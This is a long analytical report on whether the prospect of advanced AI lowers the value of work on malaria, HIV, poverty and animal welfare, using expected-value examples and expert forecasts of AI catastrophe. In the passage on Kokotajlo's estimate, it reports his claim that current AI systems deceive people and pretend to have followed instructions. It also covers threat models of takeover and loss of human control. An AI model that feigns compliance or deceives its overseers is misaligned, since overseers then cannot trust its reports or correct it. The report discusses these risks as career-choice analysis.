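# Which AI futures leave room for careers outside AI to matter

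## Why would advanced AI make other careers matter less?

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out which uses of money and working time do the most good. For most of its history they have concentrated on global health and poverty, animal welfare, and threats to human survival. Many have since moved to AI safety, the effort to keep powerful AI systems from doing great harm. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025), who helped found the movement, describes it as at a crossroads, with some people expecting it to fade away and others wanting it to concentrate again on health and animals. He wants it to take on the whole transition to a society with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a growing sense among the movement's leading people and organisations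 that making AGI go well is "functionally all that matters".

This shift rests partly on the argument that, if advanced AI is coming, it will either ruin the world or fix it, and in both cases earlier work in any other career, such as on malaria or poverty, will have made little difference.

Consider a graduate in statistics with two job offers. One is from an organisation that fights malaria. The other is from a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The malaria job has a well-measured payoff: Todd, in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, cites the charity evaluator GiveWell for the claim that some charities can save a child's life with a $3,000 donation, where many government agencies in rich countries will spend over $1 million to save one. The AI job has no such figure, but few people do it. By the estimate in 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s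 biggest problems*, only a few thousand people work on the most important challenges from AI. (80,000 Hours gives careers advice, and made AGI its main focus in 2025.)

In *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas*, someone who works for the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that funds bednets, writes that AGI timelines don't matter to the daily job of making net distributions efficient, but that AGI will certainly affect distributions once it arrives. The graduate is in a different position because she is deciding about several decades of work.

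### Five kinds of future

In this report, *work outside AI* means work on problems such as malaria, poverty, farm animal welfare or climate change, rather than on how AI develops. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes civilisation at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A person's *timelines* are the probabilities she assigns to a given level of AI arriving in each year. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every intellectual task. An AI is *aligned* if its goals fit what people value.

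The graduate can sort what might happen into five kinds of future:

| Future | What happens |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI leads to human extinction, permanent loss of human control or mass death. |
| Very good outcome | AI follows good aims and removes most present problems. |
| Muddled future | Powerful AI arrives, most people survive, and large present problems remain. |
| Slow future | Transformative AI arrives only after decades, or takes decades to spread. |
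| Non-transformative future | AI changes the world no more than earlier major technologies did. |

These categories can overlap. Transformative AI might arrive in 2080 and then kill everyone, which would be both slow and catastrophic. The arithmetic below counts each possible future only once, and it counts this one as slow because the graduate will have finished her career before the catastrophe affects its results.

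### The dilemma

With those terms in place, the argument has this form:

1. A catastrophe destroys the results of work outside AI.
2. A very good outcome makes those results redundant, because AI removes the problem whether or not anyone worked on it beforehand.
3. So work outside AI has its value mostly in muddled, slow and non-transformative futures.

Nothing yet follows about how large that value is. To reach the conclusion that the graduate should turn down the malaria job, a defender has to add a further premise:

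4. Muddled, slow and non-transformative futures are improbable.

The standard way to put a number on a career with uncertain results is its *expected value*. For each future, take the probability that it comes about, multiply by the good that the career does if it does come about, and add up the products:

EV(career) = Σ p(future) × good done in that future

"Good done" here means the difference the career makes, that is, how well things go with the graduate's work minus how well they would have gone without it. *Leverage* is the name for this quantity when it stands alone, before anyone multiplies it by a probability. Written out for the malaria job, the sum has five terms:

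EV(malaria) = p(catastrophe) × good in a catastrophe
 + p(very good) × good in a very good outcome
 + p(muddled) × good in a muddled future
 + p(slow) × good in a slow future
 + p(non-transformative) × good in a non-transformative future

Premises 1 and 2 each set the good done in one of these terms to about zero. After a catastrophe, the world is equally ruined with or without the graduate's work, and after a very good outcome, malaria is gone either way. The premises don't change the other three terms.

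The argument then depends heavily on premise 4, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the malaria career does 100 units of good in each of the last three futures and none in the first two. If the graduate gives catastrophe a 10% chance, a very good outcome 30%, and the other three futures 60% between them, her career has an expected value of 60 units, which is a real loss but hardly makes the work pointless. If she gives catastrophe and a very good outcome 45% each, the expected value drops to 10. Someone can therefore accept both halves of the dilemma and still think malaria work keeps most of its value.

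AI can also change a career's leverage. Suppose, under the milder probabilities, that the muddled future gets 30 of the 60 points and that AI leaves the world's poor worse off there, so the same career does 200 units of good. The total then rises to 90. A full estimate has to include AI's effect on all five terms.

Malaria work does some of its good before transformative AI arrives, and that good doesn't depend on how AI turns out. How much arrives in time depends on the work's *payoff time*, the delay between doing the work and the good it produces. For a bednet the delay is short, but for a research programme it may be thirty years. If the graduate thinks there is an even chance of transformative AI within twenty years, then it will more likely than not arrive before the research produces its benefits, while many of the nets will already have protected people. As stated, premises 1 and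 2 leave out this earlier good. Anyone defending them has to argue either that it is small or that it, too, somehow stops counting.

### Who makes the argument

People mostly make this argument in forum posts and conversation, and often make only half of it. Albert (2025), in *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?*, makes the redundancy argument by asking why anyone who expects superintelligence spends time and money on problems that it will probably solve if it is aligned with human values. He guesses that people may not know what superintelligence could do, may expect it late, may care about one cause in particular, may think present suffering matters in itself, or may doubt that AI can fix certain problems. He finds the risks of extinction, a global totalitarian regime and other major catastrophes more pressing than any of these reasons.

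That last step differs from premise 1 because Albert argues that preventing the catastrophe matters more than malaria work, not that the catastrophe would wipe out the good such work has done. One commenter replied that even if AGI were certain to come in five years and eradicate all disease, many children would die of malaria before then, and donations could reduce the number.

Both halves appear together in *EA and AI safety schism*, whose writer moved from general effective altruism into operations work for AI safety. The post states premise 4 outright, saying that AI that outdoes humans at everything "either kills us all or solves all problems" and that the chance that neither happens within a couple of decades "seems small". The writer admits to offering little support for this, and presents the post as a way of working through a private conflict between two sets of beliefs.

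It is harder to say how widely people hold this view. Hayley Clatterbuck and a co-author who signs as arvomm, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, reported in July 2025 that they had often heard it at an effective altruism conference in the San Francisco Bay Area. Some of the people who voiced it worked outside AI and were doubting their own projects. Potential funders had also told the two that they were sceptical of paying for work outside AI. Clatterbuck and arvomm describe pressure on projects either to do a lot of good within a couple of years, before AGI, or to follow a plan designed to do good in a future with AI. They call this evidence anecdotal. If funders do think this way, the argument will affect who can pay the graduate, even if it is wrong.

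### AI as a bottleneck

Clatterbuck and arvomm reject the argument, but they first try to give it a general structure. They begin with three versions of it. Aligned superintelligence will solve the problems, misaligned AI will destroy everything that other work achieved, or AI will change the world so much that present plans become obsolete and people should save their resources until the dust settles. The appeal to obsolete plans goes beyond the dilemma, because it threatens the value of work in muddled futures as well. Behind all three versions the two find the same chain of premises, which in paraphrase is:

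- (a) The arrival of advanced AI is a bottleneck through which the value of the future flows, and work in other areas has no significant independent effect on that future.
- (b) If so, the only effective thing to do is to make the arrival of AI go well.
- (c) The only effective way to do that is direct work on AI, such as safety and alignment research.

The conclusion is that direct work on AI is the only effective thing to do. The two authors admit that this wording is too strong, since someone can rank AI first without thinking everything else useless. They also call it vague, because "effective" might mean cost-effective, tractable, or merely likely to make some difference.

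The dilemma is an argument for (a), so the case for (a) is weaker if some good survives a catastrophe, or if earlier work still makes a difference when AI goes very well. It is weaker still if there are many probable outcomes between those extremes. Clatterbuck and arvomm expect AI to bring many separate changes, spread over years and places, and doubt that it will come as a single event with two possible results. If they are right, the value of working on a problem depends heavily on when those changes reach it. Research on health infrastructure in a poor country may be useless if AI changes conditions there next year, but very useful if that takes twenty years.

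Premise (b) is about choice under uncertainty. Even if most of the future's value depends on AI, the graduate might do more good by planning for a slower future in which her own work counts for more. Whether she should depends partly on whether longer timelines would give people like her more influence. Premise (c) is about which careers help AI go well, and so about what the graduate should do with her particular skills. The answer depends heavily on what counts as "work on AI". An animal advocate who tries to change the values that AI systems learn from people is arguably improving how AI turns out. If her work counts as work on AI, the conclusion no longer implies that anyone should leave animal advocacy.

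### Undercut or outweighed

A commenter on the Rethink Priorities essay objected that the essay responded to the wrong argument. The main case for AI work, the commenter wrote, is that AI is a big deal, so people should help it go better. If AI work is worth far more than other work, it hardly matters that plenty of other work looks about as valuable as it did before.

The claim that advanced AI makes other careers matter less can mean two things. AI *undercuts* a piece of work when it lowers the work's value. To see whether this is true of the malaria job, the graduate compares the job's expected value in a world where advanced AI is coming with its expected value in a world where it isn't. Another option *outweighs* a piece of work when it does more good, even if the work's value hasn't fallen. To see whether AI safety outweighs the malaria job, she compares the two jobs in the world she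 is in.

How much AI reduces the value of a career doesn't determine whether working on AI would be better. In invented units again, suppose the prospect of AI reduces the value of the malaria job from 100 to 95, and the safety job is worth 300. The safety job is worth more than three times as much, even though the malaria job has lost little of its value. Now suppose the malaria job falls to 20, but the graduate has no gift for AI research and would contribute only 5 there. The malaria job is still the better choice. Someone who replied to Albert's post raised a similar case, saying they did not believe that an extra hour or dollar of their own would have any expected effect on AGI. Albert called that fair and admitted that he had no good answer for the average effective altruist, beyond suggesting moves such as a career in AI policy.

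Clatterbuck replied to the objection that she and her co-author had wanted a specific and manageable question. She conceded that undercutting would not matter much if AI work always outweighed everything else, but doubted that it always does. The commenter asked whether she meant that AI matters less than people think or that AI makes some other work matter more. The commenter supposed that something that looked like a great idea before anyone thought about AI will seldom look much better afterwards. Clatterbuck thought there were cases of both. Large efforts on factory farming or climate change might have huge effects in places where AI does little. AI can also raise the value of existing work, such as controls on the ingredients of biological weapons. These controls are now a good bet but not a great one, because an attacker's main obstacle is knowledge. If AI supplies that knowledge, the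 controls become much more important.

For someone who could take either job, I think the commenter has the stronger argument, or at least asks the more useful question, because the choice depends only on how the two jobs compare.

Undercutting still affects that comparison because it reduces the value of the malaria job. Considering it can also help people who won't work on AI, regardless of the comparison, identify the health or animal projects that AI is least likely to undercut.

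Work on AI is hard to compare with work in other areas. Clatterbuck, Moss and colleagues (2025) note in *Cause prio cruxes in 2026?* that most research now compares projects within one area and that AI fits none of the traditional areas well. A respondent to their call for open questions asked how to weigh more spending on malaria control against AI safety, when global health has strong methods for estimating cost-effectiveness and AI safety relies on expert guesses.

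Another commenter on the Rethink Priorities essay made the more moderate claim that transformative AI might cut the expected value of work in other areas by 50 to 90%. Even if work on factory farming kept 30% of its value, the commenter suggested, that might justify moving substantial resources to AI. The commenter didn't explain the range, but the five-term sum can be used to test it. If work outside AI does no good in a catastrophe or a very good outcome, and its usual good in every other future, then a loss of 50 to 90% requires those two futures to have a combined probability of 50 to 90%. Whether such a loss should change the graduate's mind depends on how much better the malaria job was than the alternative to begin with. If it was twenty times better, it would still be twice as good after losing 90% of its value.

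Clatterbuck agreed that the chance of AI solving a problem can substantially reduce the expected value of many projects, and she and her colleagues had begun to look for ways to analyse the loss. But she would not replace the claim that other work is useless with a flat discount on its value, because AI might also make a problem worse or raise the stakes of decisions people make now. Either would make working on the problem more valuable.

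## If AI ends in catastrophe, was earlier work outside AI wasted?

Suppose the graduate takes the malaria job in 2026, and a net she helps to deliver saves a two-year-old's life. If AI kills everyone in 2046, the child will still have had twenty years of life that she would otherwise have missed. She loses only the years she would have lived after that. Premise 1, that a catastrophe destroys the results of work outside AI, is therefore true only of benefits that would have come after the catastrophe.

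Relieving a hen's pain next year also does good even if AI ends in catastrophe in 2036, because the hen will still have suffered less. Clatterbuck and arvomm think it would be a pity to pass up relieving millions of hours of chicken suffering over the next year because of uncertainty about what AI will do in ten years.

Work that helped people before an AI catastrophe can still have been worthwhile, even if nobody is left to benefit from it afterward. Everyone whom vaccination saved from smallpox in 1850 is dead now, but nobody thinks vaccinating them was pointless.

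The distinction matters less to someone who cares mainly about the long-term future. For her, most of the value of saving a child may lie in what follows over centuries, through descendants, economic growth and better institutions. Extinction would end all of that, so she can fairly say it would destroy almost all of the work's value, even if the child had lived another twenty years first. But she can't dismiss the work in advance, because a 10% chance of extinction removes only 10% of the expected long-term value. Her view also makes reducing the risk far more valuable, which is a separate reason to prefer AI work.

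### How much good arrives in time

Suppose a project does one unit of good a year, and each unit arrives at the end of its year. Suppose also that every year carries the same chance, p, of a catastrophe that ends the stream for ever. The unit for year t arrives only if the world gets through t years, which has probability (1 − p)^t. A stream that would have lasted n years therefore keeps this share of its value, on average:

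share kept = [(1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)ⁿ] / n

At 5% a year, a three-year stream is worth 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.86, or about 2.71 units out of 3. The same sum gives the other entries here:

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance within 30 years | 3-year stream keeps | 30-year stream keeps | 60-year stream keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 98% | 86% | 75% |
| 5% | 79% | 90% | 50% | 30% |

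A 5% yearly chance of catastrophe adds up to about a 79% chance within thirty years. The thirty-year stream of benefits still keeps half its value because much of it would arrive before the catastrophe.

A bed net lasts roughly three years, so the three-year column suits someone who counts each prevented death as a full benefit at the moment the net prevents it. If the graduate counts years of life instead, the benefit takes much longer to build up, since a child who survives malaria may live another sixty years. With a 5% chance of catastrophe each year, the child would live only 30% of those years on average. A catastrophe could therefore cut off more of a net's benefit than the net's short working life suggests. Pain relief is less vulnerable because the patient gets the whole benefit at once.

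In a reply to *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas*, Tristan Cook shared the impression that people working outside AI mostly ignore how AGI timelines shift the balance between slow-acting and fast-acting projects.

### How probable is a catastrophe?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts and checks their accuracy, regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, who have unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers the panel gave between 19 May and 10 June 2026. As a guide to the panel's size, its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters had completed both the first survey and the one just before this.

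Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe, defined as the death within five years of over a tenth of everyone living when those years began. They gave separate answers for two scenarios. Under slow progress, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. Under rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

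| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

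If these forecasts are about right, the risk of catastrophe only slightly reduces the value of the malaria job. Even under rapid progress, a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2050 is roughly 0.2% a year, and a thirty-year stream of benefits would keep about 97% of its value at that risk. This assumes that any such catastrophe would eliminate all later benefits, although most people could survive one.

The medians deserve some caution, partly because the "slow" scenario still has AI advancing. A commenter on titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* quoted an earlier wording of that scenario, in which robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher by the end of 2030. The commenter thought this so optimistic that it made the panel's answers hard to interpret.

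A median also doesn't show how far apart the respondents are. An earlier study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The graduate's estimate of her career's value may depend more on which group she trusts than on any facts about malaria.

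Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate is far higher than either. He is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development. *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü of an interview with him, gives his estimate as about a 70% chance that the present course ends in a catastrophe such as human extinction. He says companies are in effect trying to build a new species that would run the world. He also says that present systems can already deceive people and pretend to have followed instructions, so the belief that humans will keep control is little more than a faint hope. He thinks the heads of the leading companies are racing because each fears that a rival who gets to AGI first could become a dictator.

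Kokotajlo and the panel disagree about the risk of catastrophe only partly because they expect powerful AI at different times. He gives superintelligence about an even chance of arriving by 2029, much earlier than the median expert expects AGI. But the panel's rapid scenario assumes extraordinary AI by 2030, and the median expert still puts the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at only 5%. Their main disagreement is about what such systems would do and whether people could stop them.

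Kokotajlo's estimate doesn't fit a constant yearly risk, because he expects most of the danger around the arrival of superintelligence. Suppose the whole 70% falls just after the fifth year. A three-year stream then loses nothing. A thirty-year stream delivers 5 units for certain and another 25 with probability 0.3, so its expected value is 12.5 units, or 42% of the full value. Even under one of the more alarming estimates in circulation, then, catastrophe alone leaves the malaria job with over 40% of its value. This assumes that the work keeps its full value if there is no catastrophe, which may be false if AI goes very well.

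Other prominent researchers give figures lower than Kokotajlo's but still much higher than the panel's. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). A 10% chance over a decade is just over 1% a year, close to the first row of the survival table. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate the chance.

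Hinton's remarks appear in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), which also covers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares decline to give a percentage and argue that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone dies. They think the goals developers specify in training will stop mattering once a system can rewrite itself, and that engineers can't inspect its plans. If they are right, the graduate's estimate depends almost entirely on whether and when anyone builds such a system.

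### The comparison with nuclear war

Clatterbuck and arvomm answer premise 1 by pointing out that it would also apply to nuclear war. Very little of what people do today would matter after a worldwide nuclear war, yet few conclude that everyone should drop their work and try to prevent one. They accept that a risk of doom lowers the expected value of other work, but argue that much of that value remains unless the risk is very high. If 90% of possible worlds avoid an AI catastrophe, work on health and animals will still have been important in those worlds.

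Forecasts suggest that plenty of health work will remain even if AI progress is rapid. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with 1.65 million if it is slow.

The early nuclear age also gives reason to distrust confident predictions. Clatterbuck and arvomm quote the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who wrote in 1951 that, unless something quite unforeseeable occurred, the century would end in one of three ways: the end of human life, a return to barbarism after a huge loss of population, or a single world government with a monopoly of the major weapons. None of them happened. Even in warfare and diplomacy, where nuclear weapons changed most, earlier progress in conventional weapons and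 international accords still mattered. A commenter in *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas* imagined an effective altruism movement in 1950 and thought it would have been dominated for forty years by people working on nuclear war, with doubtful results and less research on other problems.

The world may have survived the Cold War by luck, so its survival doesn't prove that the danger was small. But the comparison doesn't depend on the danger being small. Vaccinating children in 1955 would have made sense even at a 30% chance of war within twenty years, because the children began to benefit at once and had a 70% chance of continuing to benefit.

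A defender of the dilemma can reply that AI is much more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Clatterbuck and arvomm cite the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 1,000 from nuclear weapons and 1 in 10 from AI. He has since revised the numbers slightly. They call this a difference in degree and not in kind. They are right about undercutting, but the size of the risk still affects how much of a thirty-year stream is lost. Ord's figure for AI, spread evenly over the century, comes to about 0.1% a year and removes less than 2% of the stream, while Kokotajlo's 70% removes more than half.

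AI risk may also be easier to reduce than nuclear risk. Clatterbuck and arvomm grant that because AI is still being developed, working on it now may be like working on nuclear weapons in 1943, before anyone had a bomb. They add that governments may hold less of the power over AI than they do over nuclear weapons.

Kokotajlo thinks people can change the odds. In July 2026 his group published *AI 2040: Plan A*. *The OpenAI Whistleblower Who Puts The Odds Of Human Extinction At Seventy Percent*, by gcoleman86, describes the plan as the closest he has come to offering an answer to his own estimate. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree by 2029 to open their most advanced AI development to inspection, and superintelligence would arrive in 2040 instead of 2030. Richard Ngo, a consultant on the plan, has criticised it for underestimating domestic politics.

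If the plan could work, helping it succeed might do far more good than distributing malaria nets. The case for AI work would then be stronger, but the nets would still do just as much good.

### Catastrophes with survivors

Premise 1 is weakest when a catastrophe leaves many people alive. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion survivors, many of them probably sick, hungry or without a working government. They would need earlier work on health, food supply and public institutions, perhaps more than anyone needs it now.

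Smaller disasters are also much more likely than extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts answered over three rounds, reading one another's reasons and revising their answers. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by late 2030 if governments and companies carry on as they are.

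The study set a far lower threshold for catastrophe than the forecasts above. It counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or civilisation-scale harm to something like democracy. A $100 billion loss could leave nearly every malaria programme running. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarise what experts believe and aren't calibrated frequencies.

The Forecasting Research Institute used an even lower threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage from an AI-driven event. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance of happening by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70%. Respondents most often expected these events to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

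Given those causes, earlier work would help if it let services keep running when power and supplies fail. A clinic that relies on imported drugs and online records might fail along with the power grid, while one with local stocks and trained staff could keep treating people. Clatterbuck and arvomm make a similar case for disease surveillance and habits of international cooperation, which people might build against pandemics and then need in an AI crisis. They also point out that political changes in the United States have removed funding and infrastructure for HIV treatment. When the system that delivers the drugs breaks down, people die even though the drugs still exist.

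A rough calculation shows how much survivors could affect the expected value of the graduate's career. Suppose her work does 100 units of good if there is no catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 20%. If every catastrophe wipes out her work, its expected value is 80. Now suppose that half of the catastrophes leave survivors, and that her work does 200 units of good among them because they need it more. That adds 20 units and brings the total to 100, the same as if there were no risk. The 200 is invented, and it would be much lower for a programme that collapsed in the disaster.

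Permanent loss of human control is harder to classify, because it need not kill anyone. People might live on under AI systems, or under a few rulers who command those systems, with no say over hospitals, farms or laws. Clatterbuck and arvomm argue that work which helps to avoid entrenched totalitarianism or vastly expanded factory farming becomes more important when such futures are possible. That is a strong argument for defending democratic institutions or changing how people treat animals before humans lose control. It is a weaker argument for the malaria job, because whoever held power afterwards would decide whether to keep distributing the nets.

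## If AI goes very well, does it make earlier work redundant?

According to premise 2, work outside AI makes no difference if AI goes very well, because AI will remove the problem anyway. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that superintelligence could devise cures for every disease and restore old people to youthful health. Better drugs alone wouldn't end malaria, since many people already go without drugs and nets that work. A defender of premise 2 therefore adds that AI would make medicines much cheaper to produce and deliver, and would make rich societies so much richer that they could easily pay for malaria control worldwide. If all of this happens by 2040, there will be no malaria in 2045, whether or not the graduate ever delivered a net.

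The argument has force for people who do health research. *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025) describes the writer's work on cures for chronic lung diseases and reasons that if superintelligence comes soon and goes wonderfully, nobody will badly need such help in 2040. ScienceMon concluded that it was best to give aggressively to global health now, while the money could still help someone. Even someone who fully accepts the redundancy argument can therefore stay in global health and look for faster results.

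### What AI would leave of earlier work

Earlier work can do good before AI solves the problem, lead to a solution sooner, or have effects that last after AI solves it. Premise 2 is a different claim in each case.

Bed nets do most of their good early. Malawi distributed nets nationwide in 2024 and 2025. Reported malaria cases then fell from about 2.4 million in the first half of 2025 to about 1.8 million in the first half of 2026, according to allAfrica's *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases* (2026). The manager of the national malaria programme credits the nets and public awareness campaigns. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the fall the nets caused. But any illness they did prevent was prevented within about two years, and no later AI can make that redundant. A commenter on Clatterbuck and arvomm's essay concluded that AI shouldn't affect anyone's willingness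 to fund nets unless it will transform the world within about four years.

Research often does no good until it succeeds, so its value depends more on how far it brings a solution forward. Suppose a researcher's work would bring a vaccine forward from 2036 to 2034. If AI would supply the vaccine in year A without her, then

years gained = min(A, 2036) − min(A, 2034)

where "min" means the earlier of the two dates. With invented probabilities for A, her expected gain is:

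| When AI would supply the vaccine | Probability | Years gained | Probability × years |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2034 | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| In 2035 | 10% | 1 | 0.1 |
| In 2036 or later | 60% | 2 | 1.2 |
| Total | 100% | | 1.3 |

She can expect to gain 1.3 years instead of two, so her work keeps 65% of its original value. That is a serious loss, but 1.3 years of an effective vaccine could still save many children.

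The same two-year gain is worth much less if it comes later. Suppose she would bring the vaccine forward from 2046 to 2044, and AI has a 70% chance of supplying it by 2044, a 5% chance of doing so in 2045, and a 25% chance of taking longer. Her expected gain drops to 0.55 years, just over a quarter of the two years. AI can also shrink the gain before it invents anything by itself. If AI tools let her finish one year sooner and her competitors two years sooner, her lead falls from two years to one.

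A vaccine counts as "supplied" here only when it reaches children, which usually takes years after its invention. If a new vaccine would take six years to reach most children in poor countries, and a team of health planners can cut this to four, their work is valuable whether a person or an AI system designed the vaccine, unless AI would have removed the delay too. Delivery work may therefore stay valuable even in futures where research loses most of its value.

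Some health work has permanent effects. Guinea worm, a parasite people catch from drinking water, caused only 10 human cases in 2025, as KBC's *WHO warns funding cuts threaten gains against neglected tropical diseases* reports. If it is eradicated, the benefit will continue without further spending. Measles, by contrast, can return to a country that has eliminated it. Of the 59 countries with large or disruptive measles outbreaks in 2025, 11 had previously achieved measles-free status, according to Africanews' *Measles deaths hit historic low, WHO warns of vaccine gaps* (2026).

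Permanent gains survive a later collapse in funding, but AI can still make them redundant. If AI would have eradicated guinea worm in 2040, a campaign that eradicates it in 2030 gains only ten years without the disease. To make a difference after 2040, work done now has to leave behind something that AI would not have supplied anyway. The most likely candidates are people who would otherwise have died, and values or institutions that would otherwise not exist.

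### A test for what AI can solve

Clatterbuck and arvomm think that anyone who expects AI to solve a problem should describe how it would do so, especially if human intelligence has failed to solve it. Someone has to turn an invention into a reliable product and then get people to use it. Legal barriers and a lack of energy, equipment or data can slow this down. An AI system that obeys human laws will have to wait for people to change any that block its work.

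To judge whether AI could solve a problem, they first ask how many separate things have to go right. A project may need a discovery, a change in culture, a change in law or politics, and enough money. If each of the four has a 90% chance of going right, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 66%.

Next they ask whether AI is good at each of these things. They are most confident that it can make discoveries and also expect it to lower costs, but they are much less sure that it will move culture or politics in a good direction. They also ask whether AI would help the other side, since a tool that helps citizens deliberate can help a dictator too. Finally, they consider how long a project takes to produce benefits, because AI has more time to overtake a slower one. They warn against treating this as a rule, because advocacy whose benefits are fifty years away may become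 more valuable if it influences how AI turns out.

A commenter replying to Albert applied similar reasoning to agriculture. They wrote that poor yields come from a lack of good equipment, fertiliser and seed, and that only a policy change can deal with the division of farmland into small plots.

### Malaria and HIV

Malaria looks fairly easy for AI on two of these counts. First, parasites evolve resistance to drugs and mosquitoes evolve resistance to insecticides, so control programmes always need new compounds, and finding them is the kind of work AI does best. Second, hardly anyone wants to protect the parasite. Clatterbuck and arvomm note that "there is no Big Malaria" using AI to do so, though they admit that a terrorist might try.

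Money and delivery are harder problems. The world had an estimated 282 million malaria cases in 2024, nine million more than the year before. allAfrica's *WHO Warns Africa Off Track On Malaria Goals* lists resistance among the threats to progress, along with climate change, shrinking donor funding and poor coverage. allAfrica's *Climate Change and Funding Cuts Threaten Malaria Targets*, written by the head of a South African malaria laboratory, describes programmes in southern Africa that have had to scale back net distribution. Grants to countries from the Global Fund, a large international health fund, are on average 18% lower for 2026–28 than in the previous round. A new insecticide would help these programmes against resistant mosquitoes, but they are already short of money for existing nets.

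Medical discovery has gone further with HIV, which makes the other obstacles easier to see. Effective drugs have existed for decades, but about nine million of the 41 million people with the virus were not receiving treatment in 2025, according to *Global HIV Response Falters as Funding Cuts Raise Fears of Resurgence* (Olugbode, 2026). Lenacapavir, a newer drug, prevents infection with two injections a year. By October 2026 it had reached 175,000 people in nine African countries, according to *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026) from UNAIDS, the United Nations agency for HIV. UNAIDS estimates that at least 20 million people need preventive drugs of this general kind.

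Generic lenacapavir should cost about $40 per person per year in eligible poorer countries from 2027. Even at that price, a gay man who fears arrest may stay away from the clinic that offers it. UNAIDS campaigns for HIV funding, so it has a stake in stressing access over invention, but its evidence is strong, since millions of people still don't get treatment that already exists.

As an example of politics defeating a medical success, Clatterbuck and arvomm cite the American cuts to HIV treatment mentioned earlier, with an estimate of 14 million lives lost between 2025 and 2030. The figure comes from *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* (Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues, 2025), which estimated deaths from all causes, not only HIV, after cuts to everything that USAID, the American foreign aid agency, had funded, including food, water and schools.

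Cavalcanti and colleagues studied 133 countries from 2001 to 2021. They found that high USAID funding per person was associated with 15% lower mortality overall and 65% lower mortality from HIV, after adjusting for income, health spending, sanitation and other differences. They then simulated a future in which funding stayed at its 2023 level and one in which it fell by 83% in 2025 and stopped from 2026. The second had about 14 million more deaths by 2030, with an uncertainty range of 8.5 to 19.7 million. They caution that this kind of study can't prove that the funding caused the lower mortality, or identify which programmes were responsible.

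For HIV alone, they cite a separate modelling study, which projected that cuts to HIV aid would cause 0.77 to 2.93 million extra deaths over the same years. Forecasts of deaths from all causes also depend heavily on the cuts they assume. *Wealth redistribution policies to mitigate the impact of development assistance defunding* cites a forecast of 9.4 million deaths by 2030 across 93 countries, which assumes that aid shrinks by 11% a year.

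AIDS deaths have continued to fall so far, from 600,000 in 2024 to 570,000 in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *World HIV fight under pressure despite progress*. Governments acted quickly to protect treatment. But fewer people are getting tested or starting treatment, and UNAIDS warns that its estimates don't yet capture the full effect of the cuts. Clatterbuck and arvomm's point still holds with the smaller number, since even one million deaths from a treatable disease would be terrible.

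### Would a richer world pay?

A defender of premise 2 can answer that these are problems of scarcity, which AI would end. The sums needed are already small for rich countries. Down To Earth's *HIV funding falls by $1.5 billion, putting 2030 AIDS goal at risk* (2026) reports that HIV programmes in low- and middle-income countries had $17.6 billion in 2025 and need $21.9 billion a year to meet the 2030 goal. Cavalcanti and colleagues put American development aid in 2023 at more than $55 billion, or 0.24% of national income. The missing $4.3 billion is about 0.02% of American national income.

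These numbers support both sides. Rich countries could already close the gap but don't, so more wealth may not close it either. Total development aid fell by 23% in 2025, the steepest fall on record, and donor governments cut their HIV funding by 25%. The president of the International AIDS Society said donors were choosing to walk away, according to allAfrica's *'Science is Not the Problem'* (2026). Another reply to Albert suggested that AI may simply extend the power of states and corporations, in which case it will solve a moral problem only if they want it solved.

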